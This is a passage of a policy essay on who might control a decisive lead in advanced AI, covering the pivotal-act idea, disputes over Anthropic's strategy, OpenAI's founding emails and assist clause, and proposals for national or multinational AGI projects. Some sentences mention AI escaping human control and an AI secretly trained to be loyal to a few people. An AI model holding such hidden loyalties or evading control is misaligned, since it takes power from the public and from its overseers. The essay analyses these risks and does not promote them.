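The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed using a decisive lead more narrowly, for a "pivotal act". This is a single step, taken with the help of powerful AI, that stops anyone else from building AI that would destroy the world. The project would need its AI to carry out only one limited task safely, which should be easier than building an AI that people could trust with the whole future, and it would not have to govern anybody. Humanity could then settle the larger questions without a race going on.

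But the effect has to last. If the step only delayed other developers, somebody would have to repeat it. If it stopped them for good, somebody would probably have to keep watching for new projects and shutting them down. Whoever did that would have much of a singleton's power to prevent threats to its supremacy, even if it did not govern in other ways, such as by setting taxes. A lab could promise to pass the job to governments afterwards, but the governments would have to trust it to do so. The AI researcher Andrew Critch objects separately that merely planning such an act makes a lab a threat to others. Yudkowsky now wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, and does not support the most careful lab rushing to build it first.

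### Anthropic's "calculated bet"

In public, labs rely on a weaker claim, that it is better for safety-focused developers to be among the leaders. The forum user kouteiheika quotes a passage in which Anthropic calls its work "a calculated bet" and argues that if powerful AI "is coming regardless", it is better to have "safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. kouteiheika is unconvinced, and thinks the real risk is that rich and powerful people will keep the technology to themselves.

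An Anthropic spokesperson gave a related reason to Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. The company wants a "race to the top on safety", in which it shows that a careful developer can succeed commercially and so gets AI companies to compete on safety. Former employees told Nolan that the founders had left OpenAI mainly because they felt its leaders did not take safety seriously enough and were not trustworthy enough to control such a powerful technology. This motive for founding Anthropic is closer to the strong argument, because it is about who should have control.

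Critics say Anthropic has already moved from one argument to the other. On 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control, and it calls on people to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

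The signatories include AI safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, also signed. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports the organisers' more specific charges, including that Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitments in February and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

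Anthropic's "race to the top" defence, which Nolan published ten days later in an article on the split, is a better answer to the charge about safety than to the charge about power. The company had defended itself similarly in September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned. Fortune (2026) reported his complaint that Anthropic and OpenAI cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety. Anthropic replied that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

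The charges do not show that Anthropic is trying to dominate, because a company that only wanted to keep up would also race and might also drop a promise to pause unilaterally. They do show how hard it is to be careful while keeping up with competitors. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a vicious cycle in which looser safety commitments speed up development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen them further. A lab in that cycle may stay at the frontier but lose much of what made its presence there worthwhile.

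### From the frontier to control

A safety-focused lab at the frontier can study the most dangerous models directly, show that customers will pay for careful work, and tell lawmakers what is coming. It does not need to be far ahead to do any of this. A race to the top, in which labs compete on safety, even requires rivals. Anthropic's stated reasons therefore support being one of several leading labs, but not becoming the only one.

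To justify seeking control, a lab would also have to believe that its attempt would not make it much more likely that some single actor ends up in control. Suppose the lab thinks that, if it competes without seeking control, there is a 40% chance that someone less careful becomes dominant. It counts that outcome as a loss of 1, and its own dominance as a loss of 0.2, because it too might err or abuse its power. If it does seek control, it expects to be the dominant actor in a quarter of the cases where there is one.

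The expected loss from holding back is then 0.4. If the lab makes the attempt, the average loss whenever someone becomes dominant is 0.8 (¾ × 1 + ¼ × 0.2). The attempt is worthwhile only if it leaves the total chance of anyone becoming dominant below 50%. It could easily fail that test, because rivals and governments that saw one lab making a bid for control would have reason to make their own. If someone's dominance were already certain, the attempt could not make it any likelier, and even a slightly better holder would have a reason to try. So the argument depends heavily on the word "regardless". (The sum ignores the accidents that a faster race might cause, which count against trying.)

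Every lab can also cast itself as the careful one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. Outsiders have little evidence to judge which view is right. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between capabilities and safety, which would have directly tested whether a careful leader uses its advantage to work on safety. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

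Governments might also be able to stop a lead from turning into control. Cotra suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law over the company's wishes. Outside inspectors would have to verify both. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the industry to slow down in a September essay. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) presents that essay alongside METR's findings. A company can ask for a joint slowdown and keep pace until there is one without contradicting itself. But the request makes sense only if developers can still choose how fast to go, and if they can, nobody has to accept yet that a single winner is inevitable.

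## An AI lab as the holder: OpenAI's founding disputes and its promise to assist a rival

OpenAI's founders believed from the start that somebody would build powerful AI whatever they did. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible. In that case, he thought, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit.

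The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which collects messages released through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and the company's public replies to him. Each side had reasons to release messages that helped its case, so the record is partial. But the founders wrote most of them years before the lawsuit.

### Fear of Google, 2015 to 2016

A month later Altman proposed that the project build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he called the distributed version of the future that seemed safest. A foundation would own the technology and use it for the good of the world. When it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

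Under this plan, many people would have used the AI, but a group of five unelected people would have decided the hard questions about it.

OpenAI launched that December as a nonprofit, and its founders soon agreed that it need not stay open in the usual sense. Ilya Sutskever, its leading scientist, wrote in January 2016 that the name meant everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk agreed. Sutskever worried that AI's abilities might jump suddenly and that, if unsafe AI was easier to build than safe AI, publishing everything would help anyone unscrupulous with enough hardware.

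Musk himself feared DeepMind, the London lab that Google had bought. In February 2016, replying to a question about salaries from Greg Brockman, another co-founder, he advised paying whatever it took to get the best people. He said that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He offered no evidence for that description.

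The following month Brockman put the case for a second lab more carefully. He wrote that if many AI agents had about the same capabilities, "they could keep any one bad actor in check". This argument for several centres of power works only while the competitors stay roughly level, but OpenAI's founders also wanted to be first.

### The 2017 negotiations

By OpenAI's account, its staff realised in early 2017 that AGI would take billions of dollars of computing. The founders began to design a for-profit company, and so had to decide who would control it. In July, Sutskever told Musk that the money would give them a real chance at "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born".

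Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between the founders, summarised Brockman's and Sutskever's position for Musk in late August. They could accept him having nearly full control for the first two or three years if he devoted enough time to the company. Their one non-negotiable demand was an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk called this very annoying and said they should go and start a company.

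On 13 September Musk sent them a detailed plan for the board. As the dominant early investor, he would appoint four directors, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three more seats. Musk would "unequivocally have initial control", but this would change quickly as the board grew to twelve or sixteen people. With sixteen, his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes, the least he was comfortable with.

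Under the plan, adding a director would have required the consent of all but one of the existing directors, so any two could block an appointment. Musk's four directors could have refused every newcomer and kept their four-to-three majority indefinitely. Nothing in his email suggests that he intended this, but the plan would have let him decide when to give up control.

Sutskever and Brockman objected a week later in an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that Musk's terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he didn't want to control the final AGI, but he insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. They feared that he would keep control as AGI came closer, whatever he intended now. Musk had argued that their greatest power was their freedom to leave. They answered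 that once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter more than any individual, so leaving would no longer restrain him.

They also used Musk's fear of DeepMind to argue against his terms. All of them worried that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, could create an "AGI dictatorship", and OpenAI existed to prevent one. So they said it was a bad idea to build "a structure where you could become a dictator if you chose to". This objection would apply to any founder with the same powers, even one everybody trusted.

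In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman questioned Altman's motives. They credited him with standing up to Musk over long-term control, but said they could not fully trust his judgement. They said his reasons for wanting the title of chief executive had changed, and asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They also admitted that the prospect of money in two or three years had kept them from pressing the question of control.

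Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying, and that "discussions are over". OpenAI remained a nonprofit for the time being. In early 2018 Musk told the others that OpenAI was on a path of certain failure relative to Google, and he endorsed a proposal to attach it to his car company, Tesla. He left the board that February.

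### What the trial added

Musk later sued, accusing Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a business for their own gain. A jury in Oakland heard the case in spring 2026. Musk sought damages and asked the court to remove Altman and end OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* (2026).

According to The Verge's running list of exhibits, reproduced in techyes' *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*, Musk largely drafted OpenAI's mission and heavily influenced its early structure. OpenAI writes in *The truth Elon left out* that everyone had agreed in 2017 that a for-profit company would come next, and that the talks ended when the others refused to give Musk full control. The emails broadly fit this account, although Musk himself broke off the talks after reading the others' objections.

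On 18 May the nine jurors found, after two hours, that Musk had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it. She said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the claims on the spot, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The jurors answered only questions about the time limit and did not reach the allegations themselves. Musk complained of a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026).

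The verdict therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI's leaders betrayed its mission, and the court was never going to rule on who should control AGI. A Fortune headline two weeks earlier was about right that the case was producing "more heat than light on the control of advanced AI".

### Another lab as the remedy

People who distrusted those in control of one AI lab repeatedly responded by starting, or trying to start, another under people they trusted more. Altman feared Google and Musk feared DeepMind, so they created OpenAI. Musk then lost faith in OpenAI as a counterweight to Google and wanted to build one around Tesla. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they distrusted its leaders. Musk later started xAI, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence.

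Someone who favours several centres of power can defend this outcome. Google had no equal in 2015, and today no lab keeps the lead for long. If Altman and Musk had done nothing, DeepMind might have had no serious rival. But in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, extra teams and enmity between teams usually raise the chance of disaster. OpenAI's founders added a team, and their quarrels produced more teams that distrusted one another.

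The record also weakens the claim that a particular lab would be a safe holder. The people who knew the candidates best did not want any of them to have sole control. Some of this opposition came from rivalry, since Musk and Altman both wanted to run the company. Sutskever and Brockman's objections are more credible because, in the same email, they offered to give up equity and personal control and to make themselves easy to fire.

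### The assist clause

OpenAI's 2018 promise to help a rival broke with this pattern. Brockman had hinted at the idea in January of that year, when he told Musk that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI should not destroy the world in a close race. In April Altman sent Musk a draft charter, a public statement of the principles OpenAI would follow, and Musk replied only "Sounds fine".

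OpenAI says in its charter that it fears the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for adequate precautions. So if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of a typical trigger.

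When OpenAI stops competing, the leader has one fewer rival close behind and can slow down for safety with less risk of being overtaken. OpenAI's help then increases the leader's advantage over everyone else. The promise might do some good even before OpenAI acts on it, since a lab that hoped for OpenAI's help would have a reason to be visibly careful.

In the race model, the promise reduces risk most when two labs are well ahead of the rest. Suppose three labs have capabilities of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.4, everyone knows this, and each lab considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster (an enmity of 1). The leader is only 0.1 ahead, so it chooses a safety level of 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. If the second lab withdraws, the lead grows to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. But if the third lab's capability is 0.8, the withdrawal reduces the risk only to 80%, because another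 rival is still close.

The promise also covers only a leader that OpenAI approves of. Two labs that respect each other's values and caution already have low enmity, so in the model they take fewer risks even without a promise. OpenAI would keep racing against a leader it thought reckless or malign, which is the most dangerous case.

Most of the important terms have no definition in the charter:

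- **"Value-aligned"** could mean sharing OpenAI's values, humanity's or merely its stated mission. The last would exclude almost nobody. In Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all profess to work for the benefit of humanity.
- **"Safety-conscious"** comes with no test, such as an outside audit or a minimum share of computing for safety research.
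- **"Success"** presumably means AGI, which the charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. People could argue for years about whether a system had passed that mark.
- **"Assisting"** might mean anything from technical advice to handing over staff, computers and model weights.

The charter also doesn't say who decides when the promise applies. OpenAI would have to estimate a rival's chance of success from the outside, and the rival's best models may be secret. By default OpenAI's board would decide, and its decision could cost investors a lot of money. OpenAI recognized this conflict in 2019, when it created a company with capped returns for investors. A draft announcement in the *OpenAI Email Archives* promised that only directors without a financial stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the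 mission.

The present structure is less reassuring. According to the critical site *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of the eleven directors of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation also sit on the board of the for-profit company it controls. Those nine would have to weigh a promise to humanity against the value of a company they also direct.

The clause could end a race by putting most of the talent and computing into one project, but the charter has no rule about who could overrule that project, a question of control the founders had fought over in 2017.

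### How the promise fared

The first test came within about a year. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now Anthropic's chief executive, had argued for the clause, according to Tech Brew's description of his notes. When OpenAI negotiated an investment from Microsoft in 2019, he gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with the clause at the top, and Altman agreed. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found that Microsoft would be able to block any merger. He recalled thinking that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed". When he confronted Altman, Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him. This account comes from a New Yorker investigation quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*.

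Amodei now runs OpenAI's main competitor and is not a neutral witness. If the account is right, the timing is awkward for OpenAI, because in the March draft it had told the public it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation even if investors got nothing. A veto over mergers would have let an investor block the fullest form of help, though OpenAI could still have abandoned its own project or given a rival advice.

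In November 2023 OpenAI's board reportedly considered a merger for a different reason. According to the New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, excerpted in reallyducksoup's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (2026), Sutskever had sent the board memos accusing Altman of lying and had told a fellow director that he didn't think Altman was "the guy who should have his finger on the button". The directors fired Altman. The Information and Reuters reported at the time that the board then asked Amodei to replace him and raised the possibility of merging with Anthropic. Amodei declined both.

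This episode was a poor test of the clause. OpenAI had the stronger models at the time, so nobody could say that Anthropic was about to reach AGI first, and the directors were looking for a new leader in a crisis. It still shows that the other lab has to agree, and that a board has to stay in office long enough to give up its company's independence. Altman was back in less than five days, and three of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

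The situation in 2026 is much closer to the one OpenAI described. Anthropic presents itself as a safety-focused lab, its released models are about level with OpenAI's, and Google is some way behind on the hardest tests. AGI within two years no longer sounds far-fetched. OpenAI thinks AI may be doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

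Yet the two companies compete as hard as ever. OpenAI could say that Anthropic isn't ahead, or isn't careful enough, and many signatories of the November statement against Anthropic would agree with the second point. The clause is too vague for an outsider to prove OpenAI wrong. It also doesn't cover a tie, in which each lab can wait for the other to stop competing.

### The 2026 principles

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published a new statement, Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, with five headings: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It differs from the charter most on what to do about other developers:

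| Subject | Charter, 2018 | *Our principles*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated power | Avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power" | Resist it, through wide access and democratic decisions |
| A careful rival close to AGI | Stop competing and help it | No such promise |
| Working with others | Cooperate with research and policy institutions | Expect to work at times with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" before going further |
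| Changes to the rules | No provision | Be open about when, how and why they change |

Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, concludes that OpenAI will no longer step aside. That is a natural reading, but OpenAI didn't withdraw the old promise in the new text, which never mentions the charter. The charter page still carried the clause in late June, two months later. For a company that had just promised to explain changes to its principles, this is a strange thing to leave unclear. (A separate AGI clause, which would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived, appears to have lapsed the day after the principles came out, according to Willison (2026).)

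One advantage of the new language is that several labs at nearly the same level could solve a safety problem together before any of them went further, and none would have to stop competing. But Altman wrote only that OpenAI expects to need such periods, whereas the charter committed it to a specific act that would require a major sacrifice.

### Access as the safeguard

Earlier that month, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his home, Altman had written about the struggle among AI companies in terms of Tolkien's ring of power. He thought that people who have seen AGI can't stop trying to control it. The only solution he could think of was to share the technology broadly and "for no one to have the ring". He wanted OpenAI to have a say "but not to have all the power", and was proud of having resisted Musk's demand for control, as reported in The Decoder's *Someone threw a Molotov cocktail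 at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home*. At an earlier TED event, an interviewer had asked Altman about Musk's claim that the ring had corrupted him, and *OpenAI #13* notes that the charge could plausibly apply to Musk as well.

OpenAI has made the same defence for years. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* it predicted that democratised access would lead to decentralised power, and in *Built for broad benefit* it says a future with broadly distributed power is safer. The argument has some merit, because millions of people with capable AI could check a company's claims, defend their computers and start competing businesses. A lab that kept its best system to itself would have a far greater advantage over them than one that shared it.

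Access to AGI does not give people control over it. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* points out that Altman's alternative to concentrated power is letting people use AGI, rather than having a range of competing providers. OpenAI can supply AGI to everyone while remaining at the centre. Its customers cannot decide what the next model will refuse to do, keep the current one running after OpenAI withdraws it, or use models that the company keeps for its own staff. Altman also writes that OpenAI may at times have to trade some of its users' empowerment for resilience. That may be wise, but user empowerment is a weak safeguard against OpenAI if the company can reduce it at will.

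Altman partly accepts this. His first principle also requires that democratic processes, not just AI labs, settle the key decisions about AI. OpenAI has called for an international body that could slow development. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, he and Brockman write that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". They want every frontier lab to accept shared limits on how far AI may exceed people, and they want proof of adequate safeguards before each step up.

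This addresses the race better than access alone, and unlike the assist clause, it would not leave one project ahead. But the post has the same weakness as the charter. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the two men do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obey it, or what would happen to a lab that did not.

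## A national project or a coalition of democracies as the holder

When Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" in 2015, he meant a private nonprofit. By 2024 others wanted the United States government to take charge of building AGI, alone or with its allies, which would be closer to the original Manhattan Project.

### Aschenbrenner's Project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to spend trillions on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He said the government might own the labs outright, but he expected something more like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, perhaps a joint venture between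 labs, cloud companies and the government.

Aschenbrenner called this mainly a forecast, but he also argued that the alternatives were worse. He thought private labs could not keep out Chinese spies, and that competition might push them through an intelligence explosion without stopping for safety. He thought regulation would be too slow, because the situation would change every week and the evidence would be ambiguous. He also thought it absurd to let "a random CEO" command what would be the world's most powerful weapon. He wanted a government chain of command, as for nuclear weapons, with a role for Congress and perhaps Senate confirmation of the project's key officials. He did not specify the remaining checks and balances, and complained that hardly anyone was working on them.

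The plan depends on a long lead. In *IIId. The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner compares superintelligence to the technology that decided the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology and won the ground war in 100 hours, with 292 coalition dead. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. To get that lead, he would secure the labs, pool the West's chips and scientists, and bring in allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea. He hopes for about two years, because a side only two months ahead would not have time to pause for safety. Judging by released models, the United States' lead is well short of two years.

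He doesn't expect a treaty to work as an alternative. The superpowers could cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so a side that cheated by building a few more would have gained little. But if a few months' lead in AI brings dominance, a country could gain it by breaking the treaty with a secret crash programme.

The US would offer other countries a share of the peaceful benefits, and promise not to use superintelligence offensively against them, if they gave up their own superintelligence projects. It would make its offer to China only once it was clear that the US would win. It would then guarantee not to interfere in China's affairs, in exchange for limits on proliferation and shared safety rules.

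China would find this offer hard to trust because it would be relying on a promise from a country that no longer needed anything from it. If China expected to end up in that position, it would have reason to act earlier, perhaps by sabotage. Aschenbrenner hopes the deal would prevent such attempts.

Aschenbrenner sets no date for the end of American control. Companies could turn to civilian uses "once the initial peril has passed", but the government would keep control of military uses. A project that enforced limits on everyone else's AI would make the United States a hegemon. If the country could also destroy other countries' nuclear forces before they were used, as he thinks likely, it would be close to a singleton.

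### The commission's recommendation

Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress on the security implications of trade with China (*2024 Executive Summary*, 2024), took up the idea. According to the government technology site MeriTalk, the first of the commission's 32 recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

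The commissioners suggested two ways to do this, eWeek reports. The executive branch would get multi-year contracting authority and money for leading AI companies, and the defence secretary would give AI projects a "DX rating", which obliges suppliers to fill those projects' orders first.

They did not say who would command the finished system, what China would get for staying out of the race, or when the programme would end. They wanted the United States to get AGI first, but did not argue that it should then govern everyone else's AI. The recommendation therefore only weakly supports a single controlling actor. It supports American entry into a race that Aschenbrenner, at least, hoped would end in a settlement.

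### Amodei's entente

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would hold the lead in AI. The coalition would secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and offer AI's benefits to a growing group of countries in return for supporting its efforts to promote democracy. Its worst adversaries would become increasingly isolated, and would eventually be better off giving up the competition and accepting the same bargain.

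The member governments would make the decisions in close cooperation with AI companies, but Amodei did not explain how they would settle disagreements. He thought even a temporary lead would help, but he hoped democracies could make it permanent, an outcome he called an "eternal 1991."

Amodei's offer to autocracies is less attractive than Aschenbrenner's, because Amodei hoped the deal would help end the Chinese leadership's rule. He wanted to give people under repressive governments AI that their rulers could not block or censor, which would help dissidents. *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China* says the new part of the strategy is that the coalition offers benefits to stop the competition and then uses AI to defeat censorship.

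By January 2026 Amodei had become more worried about the democracies themselves. *The Adolescence of Technology* ranks the actors who might use AI to seize power: the Chinese Communist Party, then democracies with strong AI, then other non-democratic countries with large datacentres, then AI companies. He still wants the democracies to be dominant, and considers denying chips to China perhaps the most important step. He writes that China is several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period probably falls within those years. If he is right, the democracies' lead is larger than the gap between released models suggests.

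Amodei adds limits on the coalition's own members. He rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely. He would allow fully autonomous weapons, but only with great caution, because he fears that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

Amodei's latest version, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, is looser again. It describes a coalition of states, each with full authority over its own affairs. Members would share chips, defend one another and reject AI-powered repression. Countries that are not natural allies could join by meeting the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world would. Universal membership would end the division between insiders and outsiders, but Amodei gives no date for it and no rule for when the founders would have to give up their advantage.

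None of these plans gives an AI lab final authority. Anthropic itself writes that responsibility for AI's rules should rest with democratically elected governments. But the entente gives a lab a reason to hurry even if it is no more careful than its American rivals, because someone has to build the AI that gives the democracies their lead. The lab can start immediately, while the coalition meant to control the result is still only a proposal.

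### Benevolent global hegemony

Amodei's "1991" refers to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left the United States as the only superpower. Five years later, two American foreign-policy writers, William Kristol and Robert Kagan, argued in the journal *Foreign Affairs* that the US should try to preserve this position "as far into the future as possible". Under what they called "benevolent global hegemony", American leaders would make the decisions and the US would spend much more on its military to keep its lead, while other countries would get peace and a stable order.

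Kristol and Kagan claimed that most of the major powers welcomed American leadership and preferred it to the alternatives. The political scientist G. John Ikenberry later explained more fully why they might. He argued that allies can see how an open democracy makes its decisions and can lobby inside it, and that a dominant state that works through shared institutions gives up some of its freedom to bully them. History partly supports this, since eastern European countries were eager to join the American-led alliance after 1991. But in 2003 France and Germany could not prevent the invasion of Iraq, which Kristol and Kagan had both advocated.

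Other countries' acceptance of American leadership in the 1990s is weak evidence that they would accept American control of superintelligence. Russia, China and France had their own nuclear weapons then, so accepting American leadership did not leave them defenceless. On Aschenbrenner's account, superintelligence could take that protection away.

Critics of the entente doubt that outsiders would or should accept it. The magazine Current Affairs objected that Amodei was arming the military of a president who, it wrote, had just invaded one country and was trying to starve another. Ryan (2026) argues in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* that a closed group cannot inspect AI development in countries it excludes, and that those countries have little reason to obey rules they didn't help write. He points out that the main nuclear treaty and its inspectors covered rivals as well as allies.

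The physicist Max Tegmark makes a more basic objection in *The AGI Entente Delusion*. He calls the strategy "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to America's own security interests, because people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. If he is right, which government finishes first matters much less.

### Merging the Western projects

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare a single merged project with several separate ones, looking at four effects.

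Merging Western AI companies into one project would reduce racing within the West, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project might still compete, and regulation could slow separate companies too. A merger would also end any race to the top on safety, including the scrutiny that rival labs give each other's systems.

Merging American AI projects into one could either ease the race with China or intensify it. Pooling the West's computers might speed up US research now and widen its lead, which would give the US less reason to rush and more time to pause later. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and might do so more efficiently. A single American project could also suffer from bureaucracy and produce fewer new ideas. And if the government had justified the merger as the way to beat China, it would find it politically hard to stop when it most needed to.

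**Security** might improve, since there would be fewer systems to protect and the government could help. The model weights, the files that contain a trained model, would be harder to steal, but they would also be more valuable and could attract heavier and earlier attacks. Hadshar and Davidson therefore think that merging projects would do more to keep the weights from minor thieves than from China. Soviet spies stole the Manhattan Project's bomb design despite extreme secrecy.

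A single Western project would make power more concentrated. No other Western project would have the expertise to expose its wrongdoing, or compete with it to sell advanced AI to everyone else. It would also be closer to the government, because a president can be more involved in one project than in several. With fewer outside experts, an AI secretly trained to be loyal to a few people would be harder to detect. The government could impose safeguards, such as letting private companies adapt and sell the project's models, or banning the project from political lobbying. But a single project could reverse a policy of sharing its models, whereas separate companies sell access because they need the revenue to survive.

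Hadshar and Davidson tentatively judge that a merger would be bad on balance. They worry that the loss of checks could lead to a coup and a permanent dictatorship, and they have seen no plan for a single project that would reliably prevent this. They think the benefits are smaller, because China would probably speed up and because the government could regulate and protect several projects without merging them. They stress that they could easily be wrong, and that doing either arrangement well matters more than the number of projects.

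Their conclusion depends on two judgements. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and someone who thinks it much higher might accept more concentrated power in exchange for a little less racing. They also assume that regulating several labs is feasible. In June 2026 Amodei was still asking Congress to make testing of the most powerful models compulsory, so the alternative of several well-regulated labs did not exist yet.

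They also dispute Aschenbrenner's claim that a government project is inevitable. High costs favour fewer projects but not necessarily one, since two can survive if AGI earns more than double what it costs to train. The government can protect its security interests through defence contracts. It could also limit the leading developer's advantage by requiring that developer to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model.

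### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

The philosopher William MacAskill tries to keep the advantages of a single project while limiting the power of the country that leads it. His model is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), he proposes nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are essential to making advanced chips. He would encourage China to join later, and he leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that easier.

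The members would ban frontier training outside the project, which would hire one or more existing labs to train its models. The project would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. MacAskill accepts the risk that this could bring AGI sooner because he thinks a clear lead would let the project slow down at dangerous moments.

Ownership determines votes, except that companies can invest but not vote:

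| Group | Share of ownership |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| Other eight founders together | 15% |
| Reserved for all countries in good standing | 10% |
| For sale to later members, including companies | 23% |

Under the plan described in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI or when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding countries. The US could block any major decision, but to pass one it would have to persuade at least five of the other eight founders. The plan aims to get most of the benefits of an international project while giving other countries influence over only a few decisions.

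In MacAskill's draft treaty, however, major decisions need only two-thirds of the votes and do not require the founders' separate consent. If companies bought the whole 23% and only shares with voting rights counted, the United States would have 52 of the 77 votes, or 67.5%, and could make every major decision by itself.

Countries outside the project would be in good standing if they did not attack members and trained very large models only with permission. In return, they would receive a share of the project's profits, access to some of its models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused these conditions would lose all AI-related trade.

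The draft treaty is explicitly temporary, and permanent arrangements would have to follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat also began with interim rules in 1964, when the US share was about 61%, and the US lost its majority under the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973. The precedent is encouraging, but a country gives up much less by losing its majority in a satellite network than it would by losing control of superintelligence.

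MacAskill tentatively considers a coalition of democracies the best feasible option. He acknowledges that it would let the US "entrench its dominance in AI", but thinks the US would not join otherwise. His main worries are that the coalition would be bureaucratic and would concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would.

### Where American policy stands in late 2026

No national AGI project exists yet, although Aschenbrenner's forecast has until 2028 to come true.

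The US government has taken smaller steps. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to build an AI platform for science around the Department of Energy's national laboratories. In his order, he compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's, but he did not merge or take over any AI labs. In June 2026 Amodei welcomed another executive order as an incremental move towards a larger government role in AI. He also credited export controls with much of America's lead, and backed two pending bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH, that would strengthen the controls.

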